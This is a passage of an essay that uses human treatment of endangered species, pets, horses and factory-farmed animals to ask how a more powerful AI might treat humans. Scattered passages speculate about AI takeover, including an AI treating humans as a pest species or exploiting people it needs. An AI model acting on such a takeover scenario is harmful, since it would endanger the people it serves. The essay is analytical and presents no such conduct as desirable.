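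An earlier paper, Carson (1997), *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reanalyzed the original answers after trimming the extreme ones. The best-fitting line was

payment = $47.48 + $8.48 × (percentage of birds saved).

The second term is statistically significant, which helps the defenders. But the line gives about $47 for saving almost no birds and $64 for saving 2% of them, so nearly three quarters of the larger payment doesn't depend on how many birds are saved. Kahneman and Knetsch would expect something close to this. Carson concedes that anyone who accepts evidence from a quick mall survey should probably count the study against the method.

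Other surveys give mixed results. Carson listed more than 30 in which people offered to pay significantly more for a larger quantity. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) reports that 27 of 59 studies of non-use value failed this test in a 2017 review by Burrows and colleagues. It is therefore common for people to ignore quantity when they say what they would pay, though good survey design can often prevent this.

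Passing the test can also mean very little, because any reliable increase counts. Some economists prefer to measure how fast payments grow, as Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) explain in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*. If payments go from *W*₁ to *W*₂ when the quantity goes from *Q*₁ to *Q*₂, the scope elasticity is roughly

ε = ln(*W*₂/*W*₁) ÷ ln(*Q*₂/*Q*₁).

An elasticity of 1 means that payments double when the quantity doubles, and 0 means that they stay the same. The elasticity in the mall survey was about 0.02 from the smallest to the largest number of birds. Chung found an elasticity of nearly 0.6 after showing people films of the Amazon and asking what they would pay to protect 20% of it and 50% of it. At that rate, people would pay about 70% more to protect two and a half times as much forest. But Chung's participants valued both areas, which made the comparison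 hard to miss, while each shopper in Atlanta saw only one number of birds.

Willingness to pay can reasonably level off somewhat as the protected area grows, since a second reserve may matter less than the first if the first is enough to keep a species alive. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study in which people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of panda habitat and almost nothing for another hectare after 200.

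What people say they would pay may differ from what they would actually pay. In a companion experiment on oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues asked some people whether they would pay $1,000 and asked others to name their own figure. In the first group 34% said yes, while only 3% of the second group named $1,000 or more. The OECD reports that the economist Jerry Hausman calls this survey method "hopeless". But in 1993 a government panel led by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, thought that careful surveys could at least give a court a starting point.

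Votes are better evidence because they have consequences. In 2020 Coloradans voted by 50.9% to 49.1% to bring back grey wolves, although most people in the state will never see one and ranchers had good reason not to want them.

The surveys are poor at measuring how much people would pay for wildlife to exist, but their results would be strange if people had no such preference at all. The most likely explanation is that people do want wildlife protected, but that this wish depends only weakly on how many animals are saved. The motive matters a great deal for the comparison with AI, although many economists would say it doesn't matter so long as people would pay. A powerful party that mainly wants to have done something for the weak could be satisfied after rescuing very few of them.

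### Which species people care about

The preference is also very selective. In *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, Guénard, Hughes and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 15,000 projects from a 25-year period that aimed to conserve particular species. Vertebrates received about 83% of the money, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*. Plants and insects each got about 6%, and fungi and algae got almost nothing.

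People depend far more on plants and insects than on rhinos, so need does not explain this pattern. Extinction risk does not explain it either. The University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025) reports that nearly a third of the conservation funding it examined went to species that were not threatened, while almost 94% of threatened species got none. More than a thousand species of lizards and snakes are threatened, yet the seven species of sea turtle received 87% of the money for reptiles.

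These projects are only part of conservation. *The bias in saving nature* (2025) notes that the data leave out much local work and many projects that protect whole habitats. A national park, for example, protects its beetles whether or not people like them. But *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* found that protected areas include too little of the habitat of 91% of threatened species. American federal agencies officially rank threatened species by how much they need help, but a species' popularity on the internet predicts its funding better than that ranking does, according to research cited in *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*.

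People may favour some species partly because those species resemble them. For a 2019 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Aurélien Miralles and colleagues showed about 3,500 people photographs of pairs of organisms. To measure empathy, they asked some people whose feelings they could understand better. To measure compassion, they asked others which of the two they would save from death. Both were lower for organisms whose ancestors split from ours longer ago, though empathy levelled off at a minimum for the most distant relatives. The researchers suggest that people respond to features like their own, such as faces and limbs. AI systems share no ancestors with people, so if they favour anyone, it will be for another reason.

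### Species people try to wipe out

People have worked hard to eradicate some species. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, deer, pets and occasionally people. From the 1950s, American scientists bred the flies in factories, sterilized them with radiation and released them in enormous numbers. A female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she has no offspring. By 2006 the United States and its neighbours had cleared the fly from all of North and Central America as far as Panama. It has since returned, reaching Mexico in 2024, and governments are fighting it again.

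Hardly anyone has campaigned for the screwworm. Jimmy Carter, whose foundation has nearly eliminated the guinea worm, said he hoped the last one would die before he did. Ethicists are more hesitant: Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues, who discussed the screwworm in a 2025 *Science* article, concluded that using genetic engineering to cause an extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely.

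People kept the smallpox virus only because they needed it, not for its own sake. After vaccination ended the disease, governments kept samples in two laboratories, one American and one Russian, because researchers wanted them for work on vaccines and drugs.

Existence value seldom protects a species that does people serious harm. This precedent is discouraging for anyone who expects humans to resist an AI takeover, because the AI systems might regard humans as a harmful species, like screwworms, rather than one worth preserving for its own sake, like pandas.

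### What is left without need

The Devils Hole pupfish provides an unusually clear test of whether conservation rests on preference or need. The fish is about an inch long and lives in a single flooded cavern in the Nevada desert. Nobody eats it or farms it, and a fence keeps visitors away from the water. In the late 1960s a nearby ranch began pumping groundwater, and the water in the cavern fell towards the level of a shallow rock shelf where the fish feed and spawn. The federal government sued, and in *Cappaert v. United States* (1976) the Supreme Court unanimously limited the pumping so that the fish could survive. The government later spent about $4.5 million on a copy of part of the cavern, as a refuge in case the wild fish died out.

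Biologists find the pupfish interesting, and it had legal protection partly for that reason. But the United States does not depend on the fish and has nothing to fear from it. People protected it for decades anyway, at some cost to a business that wanted the water. The pupfish, Przewalski's horse and many of the other rescues together establish that people protect some species they neither need nor fear, which is step 2 of the argument from conservation.

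The amount of such protection is much harder to estimate. Chung cites a study that attributed 62% of the Amazon's total value to non-use, but that figure covers one famous forest, comes largely from surveys and includes what people want for their descendants. Spending gives only loose limits. All conservation costs at most about 0.2% of world output, and much of that buys flood defences, tourism and clean water. The species projects that Guénard and colleagues counted cost just under $2 billion over 25 years. That is about $80 million a year, or one to two millionths of world output, and some of those projects also had practical purposes.

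The share that people spend purely so that other species can exist probably lies between these figures, which differ by a factor of more than a thousand. It is almost certainly above zero and well below 0.2%. Spending leaves out sacrifices such as the ranch's water, so people give up somewhat more than any budget shows.

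## On what terms do people keep pets and horses?

American households spend about half as much on their pets as the world spends on nature, even by UNEP's generous count. Most of these animals do no work, and many owners keep paying for them through old age and illness. This makes pets the most encouraging part of the human record for anyone who hopes AI systems will look after people. But owners decide almost everything about a pet's life, including whether it breeds and often when it dies.

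### What owners spend

In 2025, 77.5 million American households (58.6%) had at least one pet, and the country had 87.3 million dogs. dvm360's *AVMA marks National Pet Week as US pet ownership reaches 77.5 million* reports these figures from the American Veterinary Medical Association.

ASU News' *Inside America’s $147 billion love affair with pets* (2026) takes its headline figure from the size of the pet industry. The government's own household survey gives a lower one. In 2024 the average household spent $880 on pets, according to FRED's *Expenditures* (2025), a page of official statistics. With about 132 million households, this comes to

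$880 × 132 million ≈ $116 billion,

or 0.4% of US output. The average includes households without pets, so those with pets spent about $1,500 each. In 2023 Americans spent more on pets than on alcohol and nearly twice as much as on footwear, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on Pets*. ASU News adds that when money is tight, many households put their pets ahead of their own discretionary spending. Governments have tended to do the opposite with wild species.

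Whether people need pets is debatable. A dog provides company, which a lonely owner may badly need. But someone who wanted only company could replace a sick old dog with a puppy for less than the price of an operation, and many owners pay for the operation because they care about that particular dog. This concern is much stronger than people's concern for distant waterfowl, but it reaches far fewer animals.

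### What owners decide

American law treats pets as property. Cruelty laws limit how much an owner may hurt a dog, but they generally allow the owner to have a healthy dog killed painlessly. Some countries are stricter. Germany forbids killing a vertebrate without reasonable cause, and Switzerland requires people who keep guinea pigs to give them company.

Over the last half-century, owners have taken more control over their dogs and treated them better. Rowan and Kartal (2018) report in *Dog Population & Dog Sheltering Trends in the United States of America* that about a quarter of American dogs roamed the streets in the 1960s, while almost none do in many towns today. In Los Angeles, owners had sterilized only 10.9% of licensed dogs in 1971. The share reached half within a few years and is now close to 100%. Over the same decades, more families began to regard their dogs as family members.

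Sterilization probably saved many dogs and cats from being killed in shelters. In 1973 shelters killed about 13.5 million of them, equal to a fifth of the dogs and cats Americans owned. Most shelters killed more than nine in ten of the animals they took in. By the early 1980s the number killed had fallen to between 7.6 and 10 million. Rowan and Kartal warn that the early estimates are rough and that nobody can prove what caused the decline, but they attribute much of it to sterilization and higher licence fees for unsterilized pets. Adoption began to make a noticeable difference only around 2010.

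In 2025, US shelters and rescue groups took in 5.8 million dogs and cats, found homes for 4.2 million and killed about 597,000, according to the ASPCA's *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics*. The ASPCA, an animal-welfare charity, says the euthanasia rate fell from 10% in 2019 to 8% in 2025, but its 2025 totals show that about 10% of the animals taken in were killed. A broader count, which includes all animals that did not leave alive, is 757,000, according to the ASPCA's *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026). Shelters killed 320,000 dogs, about 0.4% of the country's dogs.

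People greatly reduced the killing, largely by preventing births. The dogs had no say in this, though most are probably better off than dogs were in 1973.

### Breeding dogs to look appealing

People who like an animal may also change it to suit their taste. Pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs have flat faces because breeders selected for them. Their skulls became shorter, but the soft tissue inside did not shrink to match and can block the airway. About half the dogs in these three breeds have the resulting breathing disorder, according to *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners*. Many also have eye ulcers, infected skin folds or trouble giving birth.

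Flat-faced dogs live 8.6 years and other dogs 12.7, according to one comparison cited in *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026). The paper also gives French bulldogs in Britain a life expectancy of 4.5 years, which is probably too low, because the breed became popular so suddenly that most of the dogs in the records, living and dead, were young. A 2024 study of more than half a million British dogs by Kirsten McMillan and colleagues put the French bulldog's median lifespan at 9.8 years, compared with 12.5 for all dogs.

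Flat-faced dogs remain popular despite this. The French bulldog was the most common breed among British puppies in 2019 and has topped the American Kennel Club's registrations since 2022, according to *Owner Awareness, Motivation and Ethical Considerations in the Choice of Brachycephalic Breeds*. Buyers choose these dogs mainly for their looks and give less weight to health than buyers of other breeds do. Hardly any of them want a dog that struggles to breathe, but many owners and vets have come to regard noisy breathing as normal for the breed.

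Charles Darwin wrote in 1868 that the shape of the bulldog's and pug's head might be called a monstrosity, and some breeders were complaining about the bulldog's health in the early 1900s. People's affection for these dogs does not seem to depend on the extreme shape that harms them. *A solution right under our nose?* found that crossing flat-faced dogs with other breeds gave healthier dogs whose owners were just as attached to them. In *Beauty versus the beast*, members of the British public preferred less extreme versions of these breeds. Kennel clubs, breeders and fashion kept the extreme shape going anyway, and the dogs could not stop them.

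### Horses after the tractor

American records show how far affection protected horses after engines replaced them. In 1915 the country's farms, cities and mines relied on more than 26 million horses and mules. Cars, trucks and tractors then did the same work more cheaply. The figures in the table come from Kilby (2007), *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*.

| Year | US horses and mules |
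|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

Horse numbers fell by 88% in 45 years. At first, this was mostly because farmers stopped breeding replacements. A newspaper item from the 1920s, *Decline of Horses*, reported that only about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918, and that 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old.

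Later, slaughter became much more important. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, compared the number of horses and mules that federally inspected plants killed for animal food with the yearly fall in their numbers on farms. The number killed was equal to 6% of that fall in 1940 and about 49% in 1956. The yearly figures add up to roughly 3.4 million animals between 1940 and 1958. Americans no longer needed these animals, and most of the meat went into food for dogs and cats, which they had never needed much.

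Horse numbers have partly recovered. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* counted 6.65 million horses in 2023, about a quarter of the 1915 figure for horses and mules. Estimates vary a lot because the official farm census misses most horses that people keep for pleasure. People now use horses mainly for sport, recreation and therapy, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). Of some 93,000 horses in Maryland households, about 3% did traditional work, 46% were for recreation and 25% for racing. Since racehorses are kept to do a job, not all of the recovery is due to affection.

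Wild horses are a purer case of protecting animals that people do not need. Until the 1960s people could round them up for pet food or shoot them to save grass for cattle. Congress protected the herds on federal land in 1971, but the government caps their numbers, removes the surplus and gives some mares contraceptives. By 2006 about 32,000 wild horses and burros lived on the range and another 26,000 in government holding facilities. In late 2004, to save the cost of lifetime care, Congress had allowed the government to sell animals that nobody would adopt, without restricting what buyers did with them. It later used its annual spending bills to bar sales for slaughter.

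### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1983 essay that workers replaced by machines would not necessarily find other jobs, just as horses replaced by tractors did not (reprinted on the website Fabius Maximus, 2015). He thought accepting lower wages would only delay the change. Farmers could keep horses competitive for a while by cutting their oats, but tractors kept improving and there was a limit to how little a horse could eat.

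Leontief expected people to fare better than horses. "Human beings are not horses," Leontief (1979) wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, because they can reason and vote. In the 1983 essay, he suggested that horses would have fared very differently if they had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party. The country could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture if it had wanted to. He proposed shorter hours and income from the state for workers.

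Keeping those horses would have been expensive. Feeding horses and mules took about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, or roughly 3.5 acres per animal, according to Olmstead and Rhode in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). At that rate, 20 million would have needed 70 million acres, almost the area of Arizona, though idle horses eat less than working ones. People were fond enough of horses to keep a few million, mostly for enjoyment, but not nearly enough to pay for the rest.

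Leontief's forecast of steadily rising unemployment did not come true in the following decades, as the Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out, although wage inequality did grow. His point about votes doesn't depend on the forecast. A vote gives people bargaining power even when nobody needs their work, as long as those who control the machines obey the government.

### Should animals be citizens, or should people stop keeping them?

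Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose giving domesticated animals something like this political standing. In *Zoopolis* (2011) they argue that people brought these animals into human society and bred them to depend on it, so the animals now belong to it as members. They think wild animals should have their own territory, much as foreign nations do, while dogs, horses and cows should be fellow citizens, with a right to live where they do, to have their interests count when governments decide the public good, and to help shape the rules they live under.

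Donaldson and Kymlicka defend the last right, which sounds absurd for a dog, by comparing dogs to people with severe intellectual disabilities. Such people can be citizens without understanding a constitution, if others who know them well learn to interpret what they want. Dogs also show which people, places and activities they prefer. Under citizenship, owners could still train a dog, and people could limit breeding if the animals did not limit it themselves. But they would have to justify each restriction by the animal's interests or by fairness to others, as they would with a human citizen. They could not justify breeding a dog that can't breathe properly.

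Abolitionists think keeping pets is wrong in principle. The law professors Gary Francione and Anna Charlton, who live with rescued dogs, argue in "The Case Against Pets" (2016) that people should care for the domesticated animals that already exist but stop breeding more, even if only two dogs were left on Earth. They would object even if pets were no longer property, because people have bred dogs to depend on them for food, water, exercise and even permission to go outside.

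Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that dependence is an ordinary part of life, for people too, and that what matters is how others respond to it. They also object to the remedy of making sure domesticated animals have no descendants. They argue that when a society has brought a group in by force and exploited it, justice requires admitting its members as equals.

The objection is strong, but the citizenship proposal also has problems. Christopher Hinchcliffe argued in 2015 that citizens must be able to understand and judge the rules they live under, which animals cannot do. The people interpreting for the animals would also hold all the real power. A dog could not dismiss an interpreter who misread it, so the proposal would still rely on people's good faith, though with more people checking.

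### What counts as being well protected?

Francione and Charlton would accept dogs dying out for the sake of individual dogs. Conservationists usually put the survival of a species ahead of individual animals, and will shoot thousands of healthy goats to save a rare plant. Whether people have protected an animal well therefore depends on whether the aim is the survival of its kind, the welfare of individuals or their control over their own lives.

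Survival by itself is a poor standard for judging how well people protect animals, because French bulldogs and farmed chickens meet it easily and yet often have poor welfare. By that standard, people have protected dogs and horses very well. Americans have more than twice as many dogs as in 1973, and horses were in no danger of extinction even when their numbers were lowest.

The record on individual welfare is mixed but improving. Most pets get enough food and medical care, and far fewer die in shelters than before. Flat-faced dogs are the main exception, because good care cannot fully make up for the bodies breeders gave them.

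Pets have hardly any control over their lives, and philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Alasdair Cochrane argued in 2009 that most animals have no interest in freedom for its own sake, because they do not form and revise plans for their lives. On his view, confinement harms a dog only if it makes the dog suffer or miss out on something enjoyable. If Cochrane is right, a dog with a kind owner loses little by having no control. People do make such plans, so a person kept on the same terms would lose far more.

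Control also matters because it protects an animal, even one that does not value control itself. A dog cannot make its owner keep it if the owner moves house, runs short of money or gets tired of it. In 2025, owners gave up about 1.7 million dogs and cats to American shelters, three in ten of the animals that entered them.

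## Why does factory farming persist when most people say they care about animals?

People mostly do not extend the concern they show for their dogs to the animals they eat. Most say they dislike how farms treat chickens and pigs, and many will vote for slightly better conditions. But few pay much more in shops for products from better-treated animals, and the animals cannot make them do so. Unlike pandas, farmed animals are needed by people in enormous numbers, but this has done very little to improve how they live.

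### How many animals people kill for food

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, about eleven for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined. Such totals exclude the male chicks that hatcheries kill because they will never lay eggs, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

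Governments record fish by weight, so researchers estimate the number of each species caught by dividing the tonnage by the typical weight of a fish of that species. Using this method, Fishcount, a group that studies the welfare of fish, estimates that people caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. About half became fishmeal and oil. Fish farms killed an estimated 124 billion more in 2019, though the number could be anywhere from 78 to 171 billion.

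The share of animals on factory farms is harder to estimate because there is no agreed definition of a factory farm. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates it at 99% in the United States, using national farm census data to count animals on farms above the government's size thresholds for intensive operations. A medium-sized chicken operation, for example, has at least 37,500 birds. The thresholds ignore how much space each animal gets, but few farms that large are likely to be roomy.

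The usual estimate is that 74% of farmed land animals worldwide, or about 23 billion at any time, are factory-farmed. It comes from *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* by Anthis and Anthis, who warn that it relies heavily on older figures whose method is unclear. They count virtually all farmed fish as factory-farmed, which raises the total share to over 90%. The global figure is a rough guess, while the American one is fairly solid, but the global figure would have to be very wrong for most farmed animals to live outside intensive systems.

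### How hens, pigs and broiler chickens live

The American egg industry's guidelines allow a caged hen as little as 67 square inches, about seven tenths of a sheet of letter paper, which is too little room to spread her wings. The European Union has banned bare cages since 2012 but still allows "enriched" ones with a perch, a nest and slightly more room. Hatcheries often trim the tips of chicks' beaks so that crowded birds do less damage when they peck each other. WATTAgNet, a poultry trade publication, reports that such mutilations are widespread in the EU, although a panel of the EU's scientific advisers thinks better management could make them unnecessary.

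Many American breeding sows spend most of their nearly four-month pregnancy in a metal crate about two feet wide and seven feet long. A sow can stand up and lie down in it but cannot turn around. She gives birth and nurses her piglets in another crate, and soon afterwards the farmer has her inseminated again. Workers commonly cut off piglets' tails and castrate the males, often without pain relief.

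Broilers, the chickens that people raise for meat, usually live loose in large sheds, and their main problem is how fast their bodies grow. For a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised strains of chicken from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the birds weighed an average of 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms respectively. Farmers slaughter most broilers before that age, but fast growth makes lameness and heart failure more common. Broilers' parents have the same appetite and would become too fat to breed well if they ate freely, so farmers keep them hungry.

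The EU's food safety authority, EFSA, recommends in *Welfare of broilers on farm* that broilers gain no more than 50 grams a day. The 2005 strain averaged about 75. According to the campaign group Compassion in World Farming (2023), EFSA also recommended a maximum of 11 kilograms of birds per square metre. EU law allows up to 42. For birds of 2.5 kilograms, the recommended limit allows about four per square metre and the legal limit almost seventeen.

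### What people say and what they buy

In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Ipsos asked roughly 1,100 American adults whether they agreed with statements about farming. Forty-nine percent supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses, although hardly any Americans are vegetarian.

The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk doubted these results. His colleague Bailey Norwood put the slaughterhouse question to a new sample in 2018, in a regular food survey at Oklahoma State University, and also found 47% in favour. When Norwood then asked the supporters whether they had realized that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses, about 73% said yes.

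The replication shows that the answers were not a fluke, but it does not show that half the country wants to close slaughterhouses. Agreeing with a survey statement requires no sacrifice, and people tend to agree with statements that sound kind. When the research group Rethink Priorities later gave people arguments for and against a ban on slaughterhouses, fewer than one in five supported it.

People are also badly mistaken about what they buy. In the same 2017 poll, 75% said they usually bought humane products. Sentience Institute's *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (2019) contrasts that figure with the 1% of US farmed animals that live on other farms. Some shoppers define "humane" loosely, and labels showing green fields encourage them to.

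Support for animal welfare is much higher in votes than in purchases. In 2008, 63.5% of California's voters backed Proposition 2, which required enough room for hens to spread their wings. At the time, cage-free eggs made up less than a tenth of the market. In 2019, Paul, Lusk and colleagues reported the same "vote-buy gap" in an experiment with real eggs.

Someone can vote for a ban and still buy caged eggs without being a hypocrite. Suppose a million shoppers each buy the eggs of one hen, and freeing a hen from her cage costs $10 a year. A shopper who switches alone pays $10 and frees one hen. Under a law that binds everyone, each shopper still pays $10, but a million hens are freed. A person might reasonably accept the second bargain but not the first. But someone who cared a lot about each hen would accept both, so the gap between voting and buying is still a sign that the concern is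 weak.

### The meat paradox

Psychologists call the combination of liking animals and eating them the meat paradox. Their experiments suggest that people partly resolve it by thinking less of the animals. In a 2010 study, Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave about a hundred students either dried beef or nuts, telling them the research was about taste. Those who ate the beef then felt obliged to show moral concern for fewer kinds of animal than those who ate the nuts, and rated a cow as less deserving of it.

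Expecting to eat meat can change how people see the animal it came from. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) had people write about how meat is produced and told them they would shortly taste either meat or apples. Those expecting meat attributed less of a mind to the animal. In another study, people read about the tree kangaroo, an animal they knew little about. Telling them that local people ate it made them think it less capable of suffering, whether or not the description mentioned anyone killing it.

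These studies were small, involved mostly students, and measured brief effects, so they cannot explain why factory farming persists. They do suggest that people can care less about animals when they need something from them. People sympathize easily with pandas partly because they don't want anything from pandas.

### What happens when people vote

A vote removes the problem of acting alone, so it tests what people will accept for the animals' sake better than shopping does.

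| Vote | What it proposed | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Room for hens, pregnant pigs and veal calves to turn around and stretch | 63.5% |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Similar rules, also covering food from other states | 78% |
| California, 2018 | Cage-free housing for hens and more room for pigs and calves, also covering other states | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | Organic standards for all farm animals, with 25 years to adapt | 37% |
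| Denver, 2024 | Closing the city's slaughterhouse | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Ending large animal farms | 15% |

Voters accept modest improvements and reject major changes to the industry. The Swiss vote is particularly informative because the country already had some of the strictest welfare laws in the world and had eliminated battery cages by 1992. In an August 2022 poll, about half of voters favoured the new standards. The government and farmers' groups argued that the existing law was good enough and that food would become more expensive, and support fell to 37% by the September vote. Denver and Sonoma had jobs at stake, which makes them harder tests than a national vote. Even so, the 15% support in Sonoma is far below the 49% who told pollsters they would ban factory farming.

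California's Proposition 12, passed in 2018, forbids shops to sell pork from the offspring of a sow kept in less than 24 square feet, even if the farm is outside California. Hannah Hawkins and colleagues, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, compared prices in California and elsewhere after the pork rules took effect in 2023. They found that the cuts covered by the law became about 20% more expensive on average, with bacon up 16% and loin up 41%.

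Farmers did not necessarily receive most of that money. Moynihan (2026) reports in *'If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market'* that Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who supports the law, gets about 5% more for hogs sold in California. His case may not be typical, but part of the rise in shop prices probably came from early shortages and the work of keeping compliant pork separate. Such costs can fall. A 2018 study by Conner Mullally and Lusk found that prices initially rose by about 33% when California began enforcing its earlier egg rules in 2015, but that the effect had shrunk to about 9% by the following year.

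### Where the laws stand in late 2026

The pork industry challenged Proposition 12 in the Supreme Court and lost in 2023. It then asked Congress to stop states from setting conditions on meat from elsewhere. On 30 April 2026, the House included this in its version of the Farm Bill, the main law on farming and food aid. The Senate's agriculture committee rejected the idea by 11 votes to 10 (AG Information Network of the West, *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language*, 2026).

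Negotiators released the final text on 6 December, and it leaves out the override. Humane World Action Fund (2026), in *Major victory for farmed animals*, counts this as the fifth failed attempt in Congress since 2008 and says that 14 other states have laws like California's. Cameron (2026) explains in *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* that Congress still has to pass the bill by 11 December.

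The EU has moved more slowly. After 1.4 million people signed a petition to end caged farming, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline. On 25 November 2026 the EU's top court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to publish a new timetable. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) explains that the ruling requires the Commission to state its intentions but leaves it free to abandon the ban.

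A proposal for hens seems close. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft that the European Commission is expected to present on 9 December. It would give existing farms 12 years to remove their cages. Hatcheries, which kill about 330 million male chicks a year, would have five years to end the routine killing. The rules would also cover imports. A separate proposal for pigs is due by mid-2027, and Compassion in World Farming's *It's time to end cages* criticises the lack of a firm date for calves and rabbits.

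The draft puts the extra cost at about 0.3 euro cents an egg. For someone who eats 200 eggs a year, this comes to

200 × €0.003 = €0.60.

Europeans can almost certainly afford about sixty cents a year, though the Commission's estimate may be too low and farms that still use cages would pay more than the average.

Hens have nonetheless gained more than any other farmed animal. In 2025 about 34.5% of the EU's hens lived in cages, down from almost all of them in the early 1990s. In the United States, the cage-free share rose from about 5% in 2010 to roughly 40% by 2024. State laws caused part of this increase, and campaigners caused much of the rest by pressing supermarkets and restaurant chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Hens in crowded barns still don't have good lives, but hundreds of millions of them can now walk about and flap their wings because people pushed for changes they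 had nothing to gain from.

### Which explanation fits best?

Factory farming persists partly because of ignorance, but correcting that ignorance changes behaviour only a little. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues assigned 1,332 students at a Californian university to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. Afterwards, the share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among those who had discussed charity. This is one of the better results. In 2025 Seth Green and colleagues pooled 41 careful studies of attempts to reduce meat eating, with about 87,000 participants, and found an average effect close to zero (0.07 standard deviations).

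Distance from farmed animals makes it comfortable not to know how they live. Few people ever see the inside of a broiler shed, and meat in a shop does not look much like an animal. Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle found that people shown a roast pig with its head still on felt more empathy for the pig and were less willing to eat it than people shown a headless one. Habit also makes meat easy to accept, since people learn to eat it years before they can think about where it comes from.

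Lobbying explains delays in reform better than it explains why the public accepts factory farming. American pork producers have so far lost in Congress, in the Supreme Court and at the ballot box. But the three states with the most pigs, Iowa, Minnesota and North Carolina, do not let citizens put laws on the ballot, so the industry there only has to persuade legislators. Lobbying may also matter more in Brussels, where a popular promise went unfulfilled for years.

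Cost matters most for the changes that would help the most animals. There are far fewer caged hens than broilers (chickens raised for meat), and getting hens out of cages is fairly cheap. A 2024 study for the European poultry industry estimated that using slower-growing breeds and giving broilers more space would raise the cost of chicken meat by 37.5% per kilogram. The industry had an interest in a high estimate, but nobody expects these changes to be as cheap as getting rid of cages.

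Factory farming probably persists mainly because people care only weakly about farm animals and can easily see how better treatment would raise prices. They would rather chickens did not suffer, but, as with the Atlanta shoppers who wanted to save waterfowl, their concern barely grows with the number of animals. This concern is enough to win a vote on cages, but not enough to make people accept a large increase in the price of chicken. Distance and habit keep it weak, and producers make sure voters hear about the price.

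### Needed, but unable to refuse

Hens, pigs and cows are useful to farmers but have no bargaining power, because they cannot withhold what they produce. Farmers look after them only as far as it is profitable, unless the law or conscience requires more. This rules out some neglect, because farmers lose money when animals die. But a farmer's income depends on the output of the whole barn, and the most profitable way to run a barn can be bad for every hen in it.

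Suppose that a barn holds 10,000 hens, each laying 300 eggs a year, for a total of 3 million. The farmer adds 5,000 more. The crowding makes all the hens less healthy, and each now lays only 270. The total is

15,000 × 270 = 4.05 million eggs,

or 35% more than before. If the extra eggs sell for more than the extra birds and feed cost, the farmer gains by making every hen worse off. A hen can only lay fewer eggs, and the farmer has already allowed for that.

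Being needed therefore increases animals' numbers but not their welfare. There are tens of billions of chickens because people want to eat them, and breeders have reshaped their bodies for that purpose. The Devils Hole pupfish, which nobody needs, has a better life than almost any chicken raised for meat. This is worrying for people who hope to be safe because AI systems will need them, since being needed by someone they could not refuse might be worse than being left alone.

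### Would abundance remove the trade-off?

Optimists can reply that the harm is a by-product of scarcity. Hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer, but people want cheap meat, and suffering currently makes it cheap. A much richer or more capable party could get what it wanted without the harm, so even a slight preference for the animals' welfare would be enough to spare them. An AI would probably not want to eat people, and leaving them the daylight that Yudkowsky imagines it withholding would take a far smaller share of its resources than cage-free eggs take of a European household's budget.

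Wealth makes it easier to afford better treatment of animals. The strictest welfare laws are in rich countries, and farms began moving hens out of cages when the change became affordable. But people have mostly used their growing wealth to eat more animals. China's meat supply rose from under 5 kilograms per person in 1961 to more than 60 in recent years, largely from intensive farms. The sixty-cent egg reform, which may take until 2040, suggests that even a very small cost can delay change for a long time.

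Meat substitutes offer a more direct test, since they could remove the trade-off without requiring people to care more about animals. In a 2020 study by Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Lusk, 1,800 American consumers chose between farmed beef, two plant-based versions and beef grown from cells. With prices equal, 72% chose the farmed beef. Most still did when the alternatives cost half as much, so a low price alone would not be enough to make most of them switch. However, the choices were hypothetical and the products differed in taste and familiarity, so the study cannot rule out that people would switch to something they could not tell from beef.

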